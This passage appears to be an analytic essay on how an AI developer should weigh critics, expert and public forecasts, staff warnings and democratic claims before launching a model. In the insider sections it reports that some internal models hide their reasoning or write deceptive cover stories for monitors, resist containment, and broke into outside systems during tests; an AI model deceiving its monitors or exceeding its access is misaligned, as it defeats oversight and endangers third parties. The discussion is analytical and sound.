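Independence does not always require people to give way. If the first friend had worked out the sum several times on paper and with a calculator, she could suspect that the other friend was joking or drunk. Her suspicion would rest on the reliability of her method, and she could have said beforehand that anyone who disagreed with a result checked so carefully was probably not being serious. Christensen notes that people hardly ever disagree with beliefs this secure. Since people constantly disagree about the risks of AI, a developer can seldom use this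 defence.

### A developer that dismisses its critics

Suppose critics object to a developer's next model because they think it could escape human control. The developer is sure that it couldn't, concludes that people who believe such things are poor judges of AI, and gives their objection no weight.

This breaks Christensen's rule, because the developer has used its own answer to the disputed question to decide whose answers count. It should put that reasoning aside and ask what else it knows about the critics. They may have relevant training, a good record on earlier predictions, or test results that the developer hasn't seen. They may also be poorly informed or known for exaggerating, and the developer may count either against them, because neither judgment depends on its own view of the model.

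Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, explains what goes wrong if someone repeatedly makes the developer's mistake. Two friends who regard each other as equally good judges watch many horse races, often disagree about which horse won, and never learn the results. If one of them were 70% confident of being right each time they disagreed, she would end up almost certain that she was the better judge just by counting their disagreements, which Elga calls absurd. A developer gains confidence in its own judgement in the same way if it overrules the same critics at every launch and records each objection as one of their errors.

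Launches do have observable results, but a run of safe ones may be only weak evidence of safety. Suppose the critics put the chance of disaster at 5% per launch and the developer at 0.1%. Ten launches without a disaster are 60% likely if the critics are right and 99% likely if the developer is right, so the likelihood ratio in the developer's favour is only about 1.7.

Elga also gives the developer its best defence. He describes Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and many connected questions, such as whether people have souls and whether rights are central to ethics. If Ann sets aside only her reasoning about abortion, she still thinks Beth is likely to be wrong about it, because she thinks Beth is wrong about the connected questions. If Ann sets aside her views on all of these, Elga argues that too little of her outlook remains for there to be any fact about how reliable she thinks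 Beth is. So his view that people should give equal weight to those they regard as equally good judges doesn't require Ann to change her mind.

An AI developer and its critics may disagree about several questions of AI risk at once, including how fast AI will improve, whether models can hide their aims from testers, and how much a safety test proves. If the developer sets aside its own views on these questions, it may have little basis left for assessing the critics. But the lack of an independent assessment is not evidence that the critics are poor judges, and they could use the same reasoning to ignore the developer.

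Christensen doubts that the independent basis disappears completely, since Ann still knows that Beth is intelligent, honest and familiar with certain arguments. He suggests that people should revise their beliefs to the extent that they have good independent reason to think the other person is as well informed as they are and as likely to have reasoned correctly. That reason usually weakens as a dispute widens, so the pressure to give way fades gradually. This also explains why nobody needs to rethink everything when a stranger in a tinfoil hat says that most people are deluded.

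A developer might reply that it disagrees with the critics about so many things that one side must be very unreliable, and that it is confident the critics are the unreliable ones. Christensen allows this reasoning in some cases. He imagines that 99% of almanacs are 98% accurate and the other 1% are almost always wrong. A reader has excellent reason to think hers is one of the accurate ones. If it disagrees with a stranger's almanac on one yes-or-no question, her confidence in her own answer should fall from 98% to about 60%. After three disagreements in a row, it is 99% likely that the stranger's almanac is one of the bad ones, and she can trust her own again.

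This works only if the questions are largely unrelated. Someone who expects AI to improve very quickly will probably also expect that it will be harder to control and that there will be less time to test it, so three disagreements on these points may amount to one. The developer also needs grounds for trusting itself that do not depend on its views about AI risk.

Elga recognises that his view might look like a policy of listening only to people one already agrees with. He replies that everyone should still listen to opposing arguments with an open mind, and that his view often requires much more deference than people usually show, because someone who differs a little on connected questions may be almost as good a judge. But a developer that followed Elga's view would still defer most to people who share its own views on connected questions. Such people have often learned from the same sources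 and are likely to share the developer's mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The developer can reduce this problem by separating out questions that both sides can investigate without first settling the larger dispute, such as whether outsiders can get round a particular safeguard.

When the dispute remains hard to sort out, the developer can still give its critics partial weight. Suppose it starts with even odds that a launch would be beneficial, judges that it would be, and is right about such questions 70% of the time. If it has good independent reason to think that an objecting critic is equally accurate, its confidence should fall from 70% to 50%. If it can't tell whether the critic is equally accurate or no better than a coin toss, it should treat the critic as right 60% of the time, which leaves it 61% confident. If three such critics object independently,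 its confidence drops to 41%.

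## What company staff, researchers, forecasters and the public think of AI risk

A developer weighing other people's opinions about the pace of AI progress will get very different answers from researchers and the public. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked AI researchers in October 2023 what pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity's future, and 39% chose faster progress while 35% chose slower. In September 2026, 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly, according to Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*.

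The two surveys were conducted three years apart with different questions, so some of the gap may have nothing to do with who took part. But groups also disagree when they answer the same question at the same time.

### AI researchers

The 2,778 participants in the 2023 survey had all published in one of six leading AI venues in the previous year. Each was randomly given one of three questions about extinction. The 1,321 who got the broadest question gave a median probability of 5% that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

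Another 661 answered a narrower question, about the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control advanced AI. Their median was 10%, though it should have been lower than the first group's, since losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction. The two groups' beliefs may hardly have differed, as 51% of the second group gave a probability of at least 10%, compared with 47% of the first. Most people answer in round numbers, so a median can double when a few of them move from one round number to the next.

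Wording had a much larger effect on forecasts of timing. Participants gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. Others, asked about every occupation instead of every task, gave a 50% chance by 2116.

Many researchers were both hopeful and worried. While 68% thought good outcomes from such machines were more likely than bad ones, 58% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad ones, such as human extinction, so a developer could cite the survey for or against a launch. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, but the share of researchers who wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 70% in 2023.

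The people who answer such surveys may differ from those who don't. The 2022 survey had a response rate of only 17%. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, but within each group, those worried about AI could still have been more likely to respond. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, suggests that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Surveys could attract both optimistic and worried researchers, because someone who expects AI to become very powerful may also fear it.

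Fifty-five percent of the researchers said that people's concerns about future AI risks were due "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" to misunderstandings of AI research. They may be right, but they are not neutral, since the concerns are about their own field.

Researchers who work on the most advanced systems also disagree. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) interviewed people at frontier labs and others who had published on self-improving AI systems. They were divided on how likely such systems are to set off runaway progress, and on the risks.

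### Forecasters and domain experts

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity with 169 participants. Some were experts on particular threats, such as AI or nuclear war. The rest were superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record on short-term questions, mostly about geopolitics and economics. From June to October they worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and revised their forecasts.

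Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that the 30 AI experts gave a median 12% chance of AI causing a catastrophe by 2100. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The 88 superforecasters gave a median of 2.13%. For extinction, which the tournament defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors, the medians were 3% for the experts and 0.38% for the superforecasters.

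Part of the gap may come from how the experts were recruited. Among the tournament's experts, 42% had attended effective altruism meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Concern about AI is common in the effective altruism movement.

The two groups also expected AI to advance at different speeds, but this explains only some of their disagreement. In a follow-up survey, participants estimated the risk of extinction by 2100, assuming that artificial general intelligence (AI able to replace human labour cheaply) would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1% and the experts' from 2% to 6%, so the experts' median was still six times as high.

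Nobody can yet score a forecast about 2100, so the organisers rewarded participants for predicting what the other participants would say. Those who did this best tended to give lower estimates of risk. The five highest-scoring AI experts had a median of 3% for an AI catastrophe by 2100, a quarter of the figure for AI experts as a whole. However, these scores measure skill at predicting opinions, which is different from skill at predicting disasters. The superforecasters outscored the experts mainly by predicting one another's answers, which Hadshar suggests may be because they are a small social group who often discuss forecasts together.

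The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers the panel's ninth survey, from May and June 2026, which asked about a catastrophe of the same size under different assumptions about progress. The median expert puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 10% if AI can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, and at 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant then. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, on the previous survey, reports that both experts and superforecasters predicted a greater impact from AI than they had expected nine months earlier.

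The highest figures tend to come from people who chose to attend an event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before an event at Harvard University, the audience's median answer to a version of the researchers' broad question was about 50%.

| Group | Event | Median probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 5% |
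| Harvard audience | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | About 50% |
| Tournament's AI experts, 2022 | AI catastrophe by 2100 | 12% |
| Tournament's superforecasters, 2022 | AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% |
| Panel's experts, 2026 | AI catastrophe by 2100, after rapid progress | 10% |
| Panel's experts, 2026 | AI catastrophe by 2100, after slow progress | 2% |

The last two rows come from the same people, and they differ by about as much as the tournament's experts and superforecasters did. A developer's assumptions about the speed of progress can therefore matter as much as which of these groups it consults.

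A developer that picks its advisers by their known views can get almost any estimate of AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the risk. The concerned group, all domain experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

### The public

AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, conducted the September 2026 poll. It interviewed 2,140 adults from a panel that NORC recruits by random sampling, and the margin of error is 2.9 percentage points. Labow reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI is developing too quickly.

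Other pollsters got similar results. In a February survey reported in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 63% said too quickly, 19% about the right pace and 2% too slowly, while 16% were not sure. In early May, YouGov (2026) found that 71% said "too fast". Because the polls agree, the majority is unlikely to result from one pollster's wording.

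On at least one question, though, the public was less worried than experts and superforecasters. The 2026 panel survey asked about the chance that, by the end of 2050, an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The median was 35% among the public, 62% among experts and 70% among superforecasters.

One explanation is that people who say AI is developing too fast are often worried about something other than model safety. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, says his main concern is losing jobs, including his own, to self-driving trucks. About 8 in 10 adults in the AP-NORC poll thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. A model might pass every safety test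 and still threaten Theusch's job.

Polls are least reliable when they ask the public for very small probabilities. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) cites a 2023 study in which a change of wording lowered people's median estimate of existential risk from 5% to 1 in 15 million, a factor of 750,000. A majority answering "too fast" is therefore much better evidence of public opinion than any percentage that the public attaches to extinction.

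### Which groups have forecast AI well

Of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament, 38 now have answers, so the forecasts can be checked against results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* finds that both experts and superforecasters underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Experts had given this an 8.6% chance, and superforecasters 2.3%. The table adds the results for three benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI models.

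| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters | Likelihood ratio in the experts' favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

The same surprise, the rapid improvement of language models, probably explains all four outcomes, so together they may not be much stronger evidence than a single row. If the outcomes were independent, the ratios would multiply to about 65, which would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI better.

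Over all 38 questions, which also covered weapons and climate technology, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups typically did no better than a simple rule that extended existing trends. Educated members of the public did much worse, and their typical score would have been near the 3rd percentile of tournament participants. Taking the median of many participants' forecasts improved accuracy considerably.

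The most accurate participants were about as worried as the rest, and the correlations between short-term accuracy and beliefs about long-term risks were all close to zero. A developer that chose its advisers by their accuracy scores would get better short-term forecasts, but it could not use those scores to decide whose view of catastrophe to trust.

People who worry about AI risk can forecast AI progress well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored 421 people, most of whom joined through the social media posts and newsletter of AI Digest, a website about AI. Three quarters of them saw more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. The group's median forecasts were almost exactly right for two of five benchmarks. On FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, they predicted a score of 40%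 for the end of 2025, and the best model got 40.7%. They underestimated progress on a cybersecurity benchmark, predicting 62% when the result was 82%.

Respondents did worse at predicting effects outside the laboratory. They expected three leading AI companies to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the chemical, biological and nuclear risk from its models to "high", which it did. But they overestimated how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem. Those who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. The survey didn't include a less worried group for comparison, so it can't show whether worry made the forecasts more or less accurate.

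Experts have continued to underestimate AI in mathematics. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and a quarter of the experts put the chance at 30% or less. The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous problems, each with a million-dollar prize. Mills recounts that in November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, produced with an unreleased version of Claude.

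Researchers have not always underestimated AI progress. By 2023, they had moved their forecasts later for 15 of the 18 milestones in the 2016 survey. A group that has underestimated what AI can do has not necessarily underestimated the harm it will cause, because safeguards may improve along with the models. Nearly all the forecasts that could be scored so far concern capabilities, but a developer deciding whether to launch mostly needs to know about harm.

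### What insiders can see

Most of the people in these surveys judge AI from released models and published results. Company staff see models months before anyone else, along with failed tests and records of the models' reasoning. Mills' sources said that some of the most advanced internal models hide their reasoning entirely, or write a deceptive "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them. Employees with the test records can check whether this has happened rather than guess, as a forecaster would have to.

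In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in "An update on independent evaluators", that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access much like that of its own employees. It compared them to the examiners regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

In "Our first phase of embedded assessments", published in November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Because METR works inside both companies, it can compare their practices in a way that neither company's staff can. This also means that its verdicts on the two companies are not fully independent of each other,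 and any blind spot in its methods would affect both.

These arrangements are voluntary. Amodei wants federal law to require them, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, recounts.

Limits on what evaluators can publish matter little to the company being evaluated, which can read everything they write, but matter more to a rival trying to learn from the absence of a warning. Suppose evaluators find a serious flaw in 80% of harmful models and never raise a false alarm. If they always publish before launch, the absence of a warning is five times as likely for a beneficial model as for a harmful one. If half their warnings come out only after launch, the ratio at launch drops to 1.7. A published report that a model passed is therefore more reassuring than the lack of a report, provided the redactions don't hide anything important.

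Government testers are another source of information about AI risk, and they can combine their own tests with secret intelligence about what foreign states or criminals are trying to do, which companies may not have. They also find problems themselves. Anthropic's "An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents", from September 2026, examined four cases in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during tests, and British government testers reported a separate case. But an agency may be unable to publish what it knows, so a developer may have to decide how much to trust a warning without seeing the evidence.

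### Warnings from staff

Mills' report on Anthropic and OpenAI employees gives the most direct account of what people with access think. The employees doubted that the strongest models can be released safely, and told Axios that those models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. Some feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and employees at more than one company felt that executives were out of touch with how severe the risks had become.

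Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". This is an argument against restricting models to internal use, since a model that resists control could do damage inside the company too. The reply doesn't contradict the employees' view of the risk.

A couple of dozen sources can't establish what share of staff hold these views. Alarmed staff have more reason to talk to a journalist than contented staff do. The sources may also have been describing the same few tests, in which case their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent sources. A developer should take seriously the claim that models have deceived their monitors, because it can check this against its own records, but it should put much less weight on the claim that "many" staff hold these views.

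The July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier* has named signatories, including OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, and Meta's chief AI scientist, Shengjia Zhao. It had 1,134 signatories on 28 July, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). But the letter contains no evidence about any model, and the number of signatories doesn't show how many employees read it and declined to sign.

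The signatories asked only for the tools to slow AI development, so someone could also have signed the letter while believing that the present pace is fine. ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN story, overstated this request when it said that they urged the US government to slow AI development.

The signatories who added comments gave different reasons for signing. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world is in a "deadly race" and must coordinate to survive. Laura Weidinger of Google argued that a technology as transformative as electricity should be introduced deliberately. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed partly to help establish that many people see a possible need for coordination. Only Gao's comment is clearly a judgement that AI is likely to be catastrophic without a change of course.

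Staff usually have money at stake. Anthropic went public in 2026, and employees who own shares stand to lose money if a delayed launch lowers the share price. An employee who objects anyway resembles the actor under pressure whose restraint had a likelihood ratio of 22. Employees' silence offers little reassurance, because objecting could hurt their finances and their careers. The ratio is lower for an objection that carries little risk. An anonymous source risks less than someone who resigns, and an employee who signs a letter that their chief executive has also signed risks very little.

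Employees of a leading lab would also lose less from a slowdown at every company than from a delay at their lab alone, because rivals would be slowed too and could not use the time to catch up. Their support for slowing the whole field is therefore weaker evidence of alarm than a demand that their own employer stop.

Hiring also makes staff views harder to interpret. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as saying that many of the thousands of candidates Anthropic has recruited joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. These people may have been more worried about AI than other researchers before they saw any internal tests. But people who thought building frontier models was wrong in itself probably didn't apply, and some who came to think so have left. The remaining staff are therefore selected for both concern and willingness to build, and it's unclear which effect is stronger.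 Mowshowitz adds that some candidates may praise responsible practices because they want the job, so their stated reasons for joining are uncertain evidence of what they believe.

Concern about a new model is generally better evidence when it comes from someone who has changed their mind. If an engineer who supported the last three launches opposes the fourth, her general attitude to AI can't easily explain the difference, because it was the same each time. Matthew Rahtz of Google, who had spent three years evaluating what AI models can do, wrote in his comment on the letter that the recent pace of progress had still been a shock. His comment is better evidence that something has changed than the same words from a lifelong pessimist would be, although it concerns the whole field and not one model.

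### From general opinions to one model

None of the surveys asked about the model that a developer has ready in December 2026. The researchers surveyed in 2023 would have given the same answers whether that model was going to be harmful or beneficial, so their answers have a likelihood ratio of 1 as evidence about it. The answers can only help set the developer's prior odds.

Turning a forecast about all AI up to 2050 into one about a single launch takes some guesswork. The 2026 panel's median expert gave a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 if progress is rapid. If progress is rapid and there are 100 frontier launches by then, each equally likely to cause the catastrophe, the chance per launch is about 0.05%. The panel defined a catastrophe as one that would kill more than 800 million people, so each launch would carry over 400,000 expected deaths. The developer would have to weigh these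 against the good that the model might do, including any lives it might save.

Suppose a safety test gives an alarming result that is 50 times as likely for a model that will cause a catastrophe as for one that won't. The chance that this model will cause a catastrophe rises from 0.05% to about 2.5%. If the developer had started from the panel's figure for slow progress, 1% by 2050, the chance would have risen from 0.01% to about 0.5%. The test raises the estimate about fiftyfold, while switching forecasts changes it only fivefold, so a developer may gain more from a good test than from settling which forecasters to believe.

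Forecasters' concern can also be a reaction to a company's restraint, and a developer that counts both counts one decision twice. In the 2026 panel survey, forecasters who expected an early government restriction on an AI release took Anthropic's withholding of Claude Mythos Preview as evidence that AI had reached a dangerous threshold. Those who expected a later restriction argued that voluntary restraint would make government action less necessary.

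Similarly, if polls turn against AI because of a widely reported incident that the developer has already investigated, such as a hacking attack, the shift gives the developer no new evidence about its model's safety, though it may show how much people mind such incidents.

A developer can learn more from its own staff than a newspaper can. Before a launch, it could ask everyone who has tested the model whether it ever evaded monitoring in a test they ran, and what they would need to see before they thought the launch safe. It could give everyone the same questions in writing, let them answer anonymously, and record how many didn't reply. These questions would be more useful than "Is AI moving too fast?", which would mostly measure their general outlook.

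## The public and governments as parties with a right to a say

Staff and evaluators can tell a developer how a model behaves, but most people affected by a launch will never test the model. Bostrom and colleagues imagine three actors who could each take an initiative that would affect millions of other people. Two of the three think it would be best to take it, so a vote among them would approve it, but almost all of the other people affected think it would do more harm than good. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that a vote among everyone affected might be morally preferable.

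The opinions of millions of people provide less evidence than their number suggests. If their errors have a correlation of 0.2, their opinions are worth only about five independent ones, and the three capable actors may know far more about the initiative. But each of these people has something to lose, and no one loses less because their opinions overlap. The moral case for counting them therefore doesn't depend on whether they are good judges.

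### The all-affected principle

This case rests on what philosophers call the all-affected principle, that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) illustrates it with Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*, in which a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet. Some countries get a milder climate and others get worse storms. Texas is too libertarian to care and the US government is too dysfunctional to notice. People abroad have no democratic way to object, and one country sends soldiers.

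The philosopher Robert Goodin made an influential argument for the principle in 2007. Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, and a 2021 summary of Goodin's "Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives" set out its steps:

1. A democracy has to know who its voters are before it can vote. It can't settle this by voting, because somebody would first have to decide who takes part in that vote.
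2. Countries usually choose their voters by territory or shared history. These matter only because people who live together affect one another's interests, so the test should be whose interests are at stake.
3. Who is actually affected often depends on which option wins. If one option would change only Ann's life and the other only Bob's, nobody can say beforehand which of them is entitled to vote. Everyone whom any of the options could affect should therefore have a vote.
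4. The list of options is itself open. People could always have spent the same money or time on something else, so almost any decision could have affected almost anyone.
5. In principle, then, virtually everyone in the world should have a vote on virtually everything.

Some theorists worry about the first step, deciding who gets a vote, because it seems to make democracy impossible. Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson (2021), in *The Problem(s) of Constituting the Demos*, reply that a decision can be democratic even if nobody chose its voters democratically. They imagine a monarch who guarantees everyone a fair and equal chance to argue their case, and then gives up power. If the people then decide something unanimously, their decision isn't undemocratic just because a royal decree set up the process. By the same reasoning, a developer could consult the public fairly without first asking the public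 whom to consult.

Goodin defends the second step further in a chapter of Fung and Gray's *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024). He argues that nearness mattered because people who lived near each other were likely to deal with each other often, on many matters and with serious consequences. Nearness is now a poor proxy for such dealings because people and governments can affect others far away. He concludes that foreigners may deserve a vote at least on the kinds of law that regularly affect them. A law on releasing AI models would be a strong candidate for such a vote, since a company can offer a model in dozens of countries on the same day.

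The third step changes who counts in a launch decision. Launching a model could expose people to cyberattacks that it makes possible, while holding it back could deprive patients of a drug it would have helped to discover. Goodin's argument gives both groups a say, so a developer can't satisfy it by listening only to people who fear the launch. Lagerspetz takes a narrower view, in which only harms can give people a right to take part. On that view, the patients have a say only if going without a new drug counts as a harm.

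### Nearly everyone, and not equally

The political scientist Robert Dahl thought the all-affected principle was probably the best general rule of inclusion anyone would find, but he saw troubling implications in it. Fung and Gray repeat his story of a friend in Latin America who suggested, half seriously, that his people should vote in US elections because the results affect them so much.

Goodin accepts that a worldwide vote on everything is impractical, and proposes looking for the closest workable arrangement. Lagerspetz replies that the principle doesn't help us find it. If the whole world can't vote on a question, it doesn't follow that a country should, because the reasons against a world vote may also apply to a national one, so the principle doesn't support any of the boundaries it was meant to draw.

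This is a serious objection to using the principle for ordinary decisions. It is weaker for an AI model that could cause a worldwide catastrophe, because nearly everyone is at risk and so the right group includes nearly everyone. The practical problem remains, since no developer can hold a world election.

When everyone can vote, people the decision doesn't affect can also outvote those with most at stake. Lagerspetz imagines 1,000 people whom a decision affects and a million whom it does not. Goodin argues that the million do no harm, because with no interest in the result they would vote at random and cancel one another out. But a million random votes typically leave a surplus of around 1,000 on one side, so the 1,000 affected people would lose about 16% of the time even if they all voted together. Lagerspetz's own objection is that real people also vote out of prejudice, or to interfere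 in other people's lives. If each of the million had just a 50.1% chance of voting against the 1,000, the 1,000 would lose about 84% of the time.

Suppose a new model can drive trucks. Drivers could lose their livelihoods while everyone else saves a little on deliveries, and the drivers might be outvoted if all votes counted equally. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, argue that the weight of a person's vote should depend only on how much the decision affects that person's interests. On this view, the drivers' votes would count for more. These weights are separate from the accuracy weights that a developer should give to sources of evidence, because a driver may know little about AI and still have a great deal at stake.

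Companies affect people all the time without giving them a vote. A bakery that opens across the street from another may ruin it, and few people think the older bakery should have had a veto. Dahl and Goodin apply the all-affected principle only to governments, although most contributors to Fung and Gray's book extend it to companies, charities or individuals. A narrower rule, the all-subjected principle, gives a say only to people bound by a government's laws. Under that rule, the public has a say over the laws a developer must follow but no direct claim on the developer. The bakery example shows that losing business to a competitor is a weak basis for a claim, but a risk of death that people did not agree to is a much stronger one.

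People can influence a decision without having a vote on it. Fung and Gray mention the right to speak at a council meeting, representation by a union, and a duty on decision makers to review how their decisions affect others. They also describe a modest use of the principle as a tripwire that calls for an investigation when a decision seriously harms people who have no influence over it. Before a launch, a developer could list the groups that its model might seriously harm and check whether each has any way to object.

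### People who do not exist yet

Future people can't vote, speak or object, although a catastrophe could prevent them from ever living. Lagerspetz thinks the principle doesn't cover them, because it gives rights only to people who can take part. Somebody could speak for their interests, and this might lead to better decisions, but it wouldn't be participation, since they can't choose or dismiss their spokesperson.

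In *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, Tännsjö argues that people alive today cannot affect people several generations from now. One well-known reason to think so is that large events change who meets whom, and therefore who is born. Without the event, a particular person in 2200 would not have existed, so the event can't have made that person worse off. On this view, leaving distant generations out of a vote doesn't violate the all affected principle.

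Even if Tännsjö is right, a developer that believes losing all future generations would be terrible should include that loss in V*, the value of the initiative. It doesn't also need to give them votes. Children alive today are a more pressing case, since they are too young to vote but will live with the results the longest.

### Mistaken about facts, or less willing to take risks

The public may oppose a launch because it believes something false about the model. Whether this undermines its right to a say depends on what the disagreement is about. When the question is how likely a model is to cause a disaster, a developer should give more weight to people who are more often right about such things. But factual expertise does not settle how large a risk is worth taking for the model's benefits. A toxicologist can estimate how many people a pesticide will kill, but that does not qualify her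 to decide how many deaths its lower price is worth.

Suppose a developer would accept a 1 in 1,000 chance that its model causes a catastrophe, but most of the public would accept no more than 1 in 100,000.

| Evaluators' estimate of the risk | By the developer's limit | By the public's limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Too risky | Too risky |
| 1 in 2,000 | Acceptable | Too risky |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | Acceptable | Acceptable |

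If the risk is very high or very low, the two sides reach the same decision once they agree on the facts. They disagree only when the risk lies between their limits. More expertise won't resolve that disagreement, because the decision then depends entirely on whose limit counts. The middle row shows such a case, and its risk is roughly the risk per launch derived earlier from the 2026 expert panel's forecast for rapid progress.

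Suppose the public opposes the launch because it thinks the risk is 1 in 100, but the evaluators put it at 1 in 1,000,000. At the evaluators' figure, the launch is within the public's own limit, so the developer has a reason to explain the evidence before treating the opposition as final. If the explanation fails, the difference in estimates doesn't justify ignoring the opposition. The developer stands to profit from a launch, so people may reasonably doubt its figures, and an independent evaluator's estimate would carry more weight.

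In medicine, a doctor may correct a patient's mistaken beliefs about an operation but may not operate if the patient still refuses. The comparison with a public refusing a launch is imperfect because the patient decides only for herself, while a majority also decides for the minority who want the model. Opposition from almost everyone, as in the case of the three capable actors, therefore gives a developer a much stronger reason to hold back than opposition from 55%.

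Experts can still help people decide what risk to accept. They can describe what an accident would be like, or point out that someone who rejects a 1 in 100,000 risk from AI accepts larger ones on the road. But that person may have good reasons to treat the two risks differently. Drivers choose to drive and get the benefit themselves, whereas a launch puts at risk people who never use the model and own no shares in the company.

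### Whether a poll is enough

The American majorities who say that AI is moving too fast are mixing beliefs about the facts with feelings about risk. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* cites polling in which 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. That question is closer to a launch decision, but it doesn't measure how much risk people would accept. A pollster could describe a model's expected benefits and several levels of risk, then ask which levels are acceptable. People handle tiny probabilities badly, so their answers might be unreliable unless the pollster compared each level with a familiar danger.

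A poll also gives people no power. If a company reads one and launches anyway, the respondents have had no say. They have not authorised anybody to act for them either, and Lagerspetz considers such authorisation essential to representation in the full sense.

Deliberative methods deal with the public's lack of information. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of people answer questions, read balanced briefings, discuss them with one another and with experts, and then answer again. In a citizens' assembly, a random group usually hears evidence over several days and makes recommendations. The group doesn't have to be large. If 60% of the public would oppose a launch after hearing the evidence, most members of a random group of 101 would very probably oppose it too. But a slanted briefing could sway the whole group, so a developer that uses one of these methods should let somebody else write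 the briefing.

An assembly's recommendation is better evidence than a poll of what informed people would accept. But the public did not elect the members and can't remove them, so it is hard to see the members' approval as the public's consent.

### Deferring to governments

Voters can remove an elected government, which gives it a better claim to decide for them than a pollster or an assembly has. One rule that Bostrom and colleagues propose is to defer to existing institutions, such as laws and customs, if the unilateralist's curse would disappear once everyone did so. Many laws already assign decisions to a democratic vote or to a body with special authority. Customs can work too. After two published studies raised fears about biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for information that people could misuse, though no law required them to.

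The rule's main advantage is that people already accept many of these institutions. Bostrom and colleagues also see two weaknesses. The institutions may be biased, and national laws don't remove the unilateralist's curse among nations, because the most optimistic government can decide for everyone by permitting the initiative.

Suppose there are five labs, V* = −1, and governments are as likely to misjudge the model as labs are, with independent errors. With no government involved, the chance that at least one lab launches is 58%. The table shows the chance with governments involved, first if all five labs are in one country, then if three are in one country and two in another.

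| How labs treat permission | One government | Two governments |
|---|---|---|
| They launch whenever their government permits it | 16% | 29% |
| They launch only if they also judge the model beneficial | 9% | 11% |

If twenty governments each had a lab, the figure in the first row would rise to 97%. Labs can avoid most of this increase by treating permission as necessary but not sufficient.

Deferring to governments can keep a beneficial model from being released. A single government would wrongly block such a model 16% of the time. With two governments, both would have to be wrong to block it, so this would happen only about 3% of the time.

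An international agreement could remove the unilateralist's curse among nations, but its voting rule matters. If five governments each had a veto, they would approve a beneficial model only 42% of the time. By majority vote, they would approve a beneficial model 97% of the time and a harmful one 3% of the time. But majority voting would require governments to accept being outvoted, which powerful states rarely do on questions of security.

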